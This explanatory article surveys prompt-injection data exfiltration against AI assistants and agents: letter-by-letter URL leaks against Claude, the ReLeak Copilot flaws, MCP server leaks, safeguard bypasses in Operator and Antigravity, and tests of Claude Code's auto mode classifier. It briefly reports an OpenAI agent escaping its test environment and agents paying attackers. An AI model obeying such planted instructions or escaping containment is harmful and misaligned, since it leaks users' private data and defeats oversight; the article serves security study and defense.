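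A choice among *N* equally likely options conveys log₂(*N*) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 36 pages, each request conveys about 5.2 bits, enough for one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten requests. An ordinary image leak can send the same name, or a whole paragraph, in one request. More pages make the method faster, and Rehberger suggested using thousands. With 4,096 pages, each request conveys 12 bits, enough to pick one name from a list of 4,096.

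Rehberger proposed that an agent should never load the same address twice in a session, or should keep a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit doesn't reach the attacker's server. With only one page per letter, the model then couldn't spell a name like "Anna". But an attacker could prepare a separate page for each character in each position. A secret of ten characters would take 360 pages, and the model would never visit any of them twice. Having separate pages for each position also solves a problem Rehberger had noted for attackers, that requests can arrive in the wrong order.

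Ayush Paul carried out a letter-by-letter attack on Claude in July 2026. Claude's app keeps a summary of details about the user from past conversations and can search those conversations. Its `web_fetch` tool reads web pages. When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, it barred Claude from fetching addresses that Claude had made up. Willison tested the rule in the consumer app and found that it worked there too. He considered it good protection against the usual attacks, but warned that developers often paste untrusted text into the user's message, and that the tool accepts any address in that message. An email pasted this way could supply the attacker's 36 addresses.

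Paul (2026) describes a different opening in *The Memory Heist*. `web_fetch` accepted addresses from the user's message, from search results, and from links on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic's documentation had listed this last source from the start. Paul built a site whose first page linked to a page for each letter. The page for "a" linked to "aa", "ab" and so on, and his server created each new page when Claude requested it. When he asked Claude to spell his name, it visited ten pages, from "a" to "ayush-paul".

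He then had to get Claude to do this without being asked by the user. Simple injections were unreliable, so he made the site look like a coffee shop's website protected by Cloudflare, which many websites use to block bots. The page told AI assistants to identify their user by following the links letter by letter. It appeared only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the trick harder for people to spot. Claude revealed Paul's name, home city and employer.

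OpenAI's rule would have stopped this version, because no crawler could have recorded in advance all of the roughly 200 trillion ten-character addresses that can be made from 26 letters and a hyphen. A ban on repeat visits would not have helped, because every address in the sequence was different. Anthropic fixed the bug by no longer letting `web_fetch` follow links it finds on fetched pages. Claude can still open search results, so an attacker who gets enough pages into the search index could in principle use each page to stand for a character.

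### ReLeak

The team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, also found the three zero-click ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it published on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes how each one uses an email to steal data. As in EchoLeak, Copilot retrieves the email while answering an ordinary question, so the victim doesn't have to open it.

One leak (CVE-2026-124115) used an image address that went through Bing. The browser loaded the image from Microsoft, and Microsoft's servers passed the data on to the attacker, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), published in June, had already described an attack in which the security firm Varonis used Bing this way, though that attack required the victim to click a link. Researchers had now published three attacks in 18 months in which Microsoft's own servers carried data past Copilot's CSP.

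The other two leaks did not involve the browser, so a CSP could not have blocked them. In one (CVE-2026-124132), Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's servers contacted the attacker's address while processing the new file in the background. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. In the other (CVE-2026-78501), the researchers broke the network isolation of the tool that runs Copilot's code and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves such environments.

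Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft fixed the code tool on 17 September, the file leak on 11 November and the Bing leak on 15 November. Cato knew of no attacks on customers, but said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

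## Willison's explanation of the recurrence, and the disputes over it

Willison thinks these leaks keep coming back because the products share a dangerous combination of features, whatever the details of each bug. On 16 June 2025, five days after his post on EchoLeak, Willison set out this view in an essay on the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

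1. Language models follow instructions in the content they read, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are.
2. No known filter stops every such instruction.
3. An attacker who can get text into a system with all three capabilities can therefore make it send out private data.
4. The only reliable protection is to remove at least one of the three capabilities.

Most of the dispute is about filters. Willison claims that nobody yet knows how to prevent these attacks with complete reliability. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case. A reader of his blog replied that this may be true of models that take in a single stream of tokens, but that other designs seem possible. If someone built one, Willison's conclusion would no longer follow.

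Willison usually recommends removing external communication. Private data is often the reason people want an assistant, and untrusted text can arrive in any email or web page. In August 2025 he pointed to a similar browser security rule from 2019 in the documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Chromium's developers may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

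### One tool with all three capabilities

Three weeks before the essay, Willison covered a leak through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools and data sources to a language model. The server lets a model read issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a public project. The model can also read the user's private projects and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's files.

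Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner posted an issue on a public project, asking that the project's description say more about the author and list the author's other projects. When the user asked Claude to look at the issues, Claude opened a public pull request that named the user's private projects.

The case fits Willison's definition. The server gave Claude access to private projects, issues written by strangers, and a way to open a public pull request, and the leak needed all three. A Content Security Policy would not have stopped the leak, because it involved no image or link. Willison had worried that people would create this combination by connecting several MCP servers, but here a single server supplied all of it. He wrote that he did not know the best fix.

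In July 2025 he covered a similar leak through the MCP server of Supabase, a database service. An attacker could plant a support ticket that made an agent copy secret tokens into a reply the attacker could read. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which blocks this because the agent cannot write the reply. The same restriction on GitHub's server would stop an agent from proposing code, which is one of the main reasons to connect an agent to it.

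### Why agents are harder to fix

Willison writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks on his list, usually by closing the exfiltration channel. "Promptly" is generous, since the ChatGPT fix took eight months and xAI refused to treat the Grok leak as a security problem. Closing the channel is practical in a chat window, which doesn't need to load images from unknown servers. It is harder with agents, because they need to contact the outside world to do their work, and because no single vendor controls the result when users choose their own combination of tools.

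As a safeguard, OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, usually asked the user to confirm before it submitted a form. In February 2025 Willison described how Rehberger got around this with a web page that sent text to his server as it was typed, before any form was submitted. Instructions in a GitHub issue led Operator to a site where the user was already logged in. Operator copied the user's private email address from that site and typed it into Rehberger's page.

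In June 2025, the research team Cato CTRL published an attack on Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions for an AI tool. When an employee uses such a tool on the ticket, it posts internal data in a reply the outsider can read. Willison found it hard to see what Atlassian could fix, since support desks exist to reply to customers. He suggested that a person should approve any reply an attacker could see.

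In August 2025 Zenity Labs attacked Cursor, an AI code editor, through Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking work. Many companies automatically turn support emails into Jira tickets, so an outsider can create a ticket by sending an email. Hidden instructions in the ticket told Cursor to find a login token in the developer's code and send it to a web address. The instructions called the token by a harmless name, because models often refuse to steal credentials.

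Cursor called this "a known issue" and advised users to connect only MCP servers that access trusted content. Willison thought this advice would be hard to follow, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. In this case, a developer would also have had to know that the company's own ticket system contained text written by strangers.

Google took a similar position on Antigravity, its coding tool. In November 2025 PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type in an online programming guide. Antigravity's agent followed them and collected code and cloud credentials from the user's files. By default Antigravity blocks the agent from opening files that a project marks as private, but the agent read the credentials file through the command line instead. It then used its browser to send the code and credentials to the attacker through a public service for recording web requests,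 which was on the browser's list of approved domains.

Rehberger pointed out that Google already listed data exfiltration by prompt injection among Antigravity's "known issues". Google was working on a fix but would not pay bounties for reports of it. Another researcher said that Google had dismissed a data leak through images in Antigravity as intended behavior, although it had fixed the same kind of leak in NotebookLM and AI Studio the year before. Usefulness therefore doesn't fully explain the recurrence, because a coding tool has no more need for outside images than a chatbot does.

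### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger's August 2025 series, the Month of AI Bugs, is the broadest survey of these problems in agents. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 daily posts. They cover ChatGPT, Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer, AWS Kiro, Cursor, Windsurf, Devin, OpenHands, Amp, Cline and Manus, as well as research agents in general and one of Anthropic's MCP servers. Some posts describe ways to run an attacker's program on the user's machine rather than steal data.

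The number of fixes is less certain. Halfway through the month, Willison wrote that in "an alarming number of cases" vendors had not fixed the problem within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger gave them. By December, vendors including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had fixed many of the flaws, according to heise online's *39C3*. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), Rehberger's conference paper on the project, counts over two dozen vulnerabilities and describes responses ranging from rapid fixes to none.

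Vendors gave a similar mix of responses to the 15 security issues described in *Takedown* (2025), a separate study whose researchers reported them to makers of coding agents. Vendors fixed two and gave them entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Two others were duplicates, and vendors considered some of the rest intended behavior.

Anthropic quickly fixed a data exfiltration bug in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent asked for approval before running most commands, but not before looking up a domain name. A lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker could receive data that the agent had placed at the front of the name. Rehberger reported the bug on 26 May 2025 and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June, according to his paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025). Amazon took 12 days to fix a flaw in Amazon Q Developer that let an attacker run commands.

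Willison's impression was that vendors had mostly left a flaw open when fixing it would have made the tool much less useful, as with Jules's unrestricted internet access. He concluded that some of these systems are "simply insecure as designed". He recalled warning in September 2022 that some systems perhaps should not exist until someone finds a robust solution, and noted that they seemed to have been built anyway.

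### Is 99 percent a failing grade?

Willison does not consider a system secure just because attacks on it rarely succeed, though making them rare is the alternative if nobody wants to remove a capability. In his June essay he called a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks a failure, and in September 2025 he wrote that "99% is a failing grade". He was answering an article in The Economist that urged AI engineers to copy the Victorians, who built bridges with spare strength because they could not trust their iron. Willison agreed with much of this but not for security, because an attacker searches for the weak point, while bad iron fails by chance.

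If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. An attacker facing a filter that misses 5 percent of attacks has a better than even chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. In July 2026, Schneier reported results from a prompt injection benchmark in which attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. If the attempts had been independent, the success rates within 15 attempts would have been about 3 and 38 percent. A likely reason for the gap is that some test cases are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts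 on a hard case add little. The formula therefore exaggerates the average risk, but an attacker can look for the easy cases and reuse whatever works.

Google adds layers of defense, so that an attack that fools the model still faces other obstacles. In May 2026, it announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent with access to users' email and files. In an announcement quoted by Willison, Google said that Spark runs each task in a new, isolated virtual machine, sends all traffic through a gateway that enforces rules against data loss, and never shows the agent the user's credentials directly.

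Three layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss one in a thousand, if their failures were independent. But an attacker can design one attack to get past all of them, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. A rule that keeps passwords away from the agent is stronger than another filter, because the agent can't reveal a password it never receives, however the attack is worded. This rule applies Willison's own remedy, removing access to private data, to passwords. Spark still needs to read the user's mail, and Willison called it a possible "top candidate" for a security disaster if Google's protections fall short.

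### The auto mode test

Anthropic challenged Willison's position most directly in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, so the user does not have to approve every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in this mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

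Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or fraud. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand, which strengthens the test. The attacks succeeded in 5.83 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex, so they could work against a current model. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

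The result is little evidence of what auto mode itself contributes, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09 percent with no safeguards beyond the models' own training. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research found that the classifier still missed 7 percent of attacks designed to find its weaknesses after Anthropic had improved it.

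The true success rate could still be about 0.4 percent after zero successes in 720 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that rate would produce no successes about one time in twenty. It would also give an attacker with 100 attempts roughly a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike, and counting only the 72 scenarios, the same calculation allows a rate of about 4 percent.

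These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but a determined attacker would practice on the current one. Attackers can also avoid giving instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a forged comment on a GitHub issue that appears to come from a project maintainer and can lead an agent to run the attacker's supposed fix. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

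Anthropic and Willison also judge auto mode by different standards. Anthropic compares it with the people it replaces, who approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a clearly dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that this was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11 percent, and he wanted protection that holds even against a skilled attacker.

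He wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's test instructions could tell the agent to use a second package first, and that package could steal the user's data. Installing one package to test another is ordinary programming work, so a classifier would have little reason to flag it. Later that month, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs. Willison, however, came to agree with a reader that this attack was not classic prompt injection.

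In June 2026, Willison wrote that training seemed to be making these attacks much harder. His post was about a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. Willison still advised against any system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

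### How much has anyone lost?

Nearly all the leaks Willison has collected are demonstrations by researchers. In September 2025 he told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and worried that people might not take the risk seriously until that happened.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to people who think the danger is overstated. It covers 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Public reports probably undercount theft, because a deleted database is obvious, while someone whose data leaks through an image sees a normal answer. Undercounting is a weaker explanation for the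 absence of a multimillion-dollar theft, which would be hard to hide.

In December 2025, Rehberger gave a reason why the lack of disasters might not be reassuring. He argued that companies now trust AI agents because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. He was applying the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance", in which organizations break safety rules, get away with it, and gradually treat the unsafe practice as normal. The idea is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

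This account of how companies behave is plausible, but it would fit any number of years without a major attack. Willison (2026) made a more testable claim in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, where he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. The worst version, he said, would be a worm that spreads by adding itself to the software packages its victims publish. He admitted that he had been predicting a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, "and every six months it doesn't happen".

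The closest case came within weeks and involved Cline, a coding agent that used Claude Code to sort the issues people posted on its GitHub page. Adnan Khan found that an attacker could put instructions in an issue's title and, through a chain of steps, steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline did not act promptly on his report, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of its package. The altered version only installed OpenClaw, so the harm was limited, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute something much worse.

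Other incidents fit the prediction less well. In mid-2026 hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link them to a new email address, which Willison thought hardly counted as prompt injection. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That was a major failure of agent security, but Willison called it accidental, and no outsider had planted instructions. The same month, Håkon Måløy demonstrated instructions that copy themselves from one Word document to another through Microsoft's Copilot, but only as research.

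Criminals are trying, however. Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026) describes two active campaigns against coding agents that the security firm Zscaler reported in July. When Zscaler tested 26 models, four made payments to the attackers' accounts.

Willison wrote in May that the disaster had not yet happened, and in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, he still hoped to "be proved wrong by the end of this year". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no publicly known prompt injection attack appears to have caused damage on the scale he predicted.
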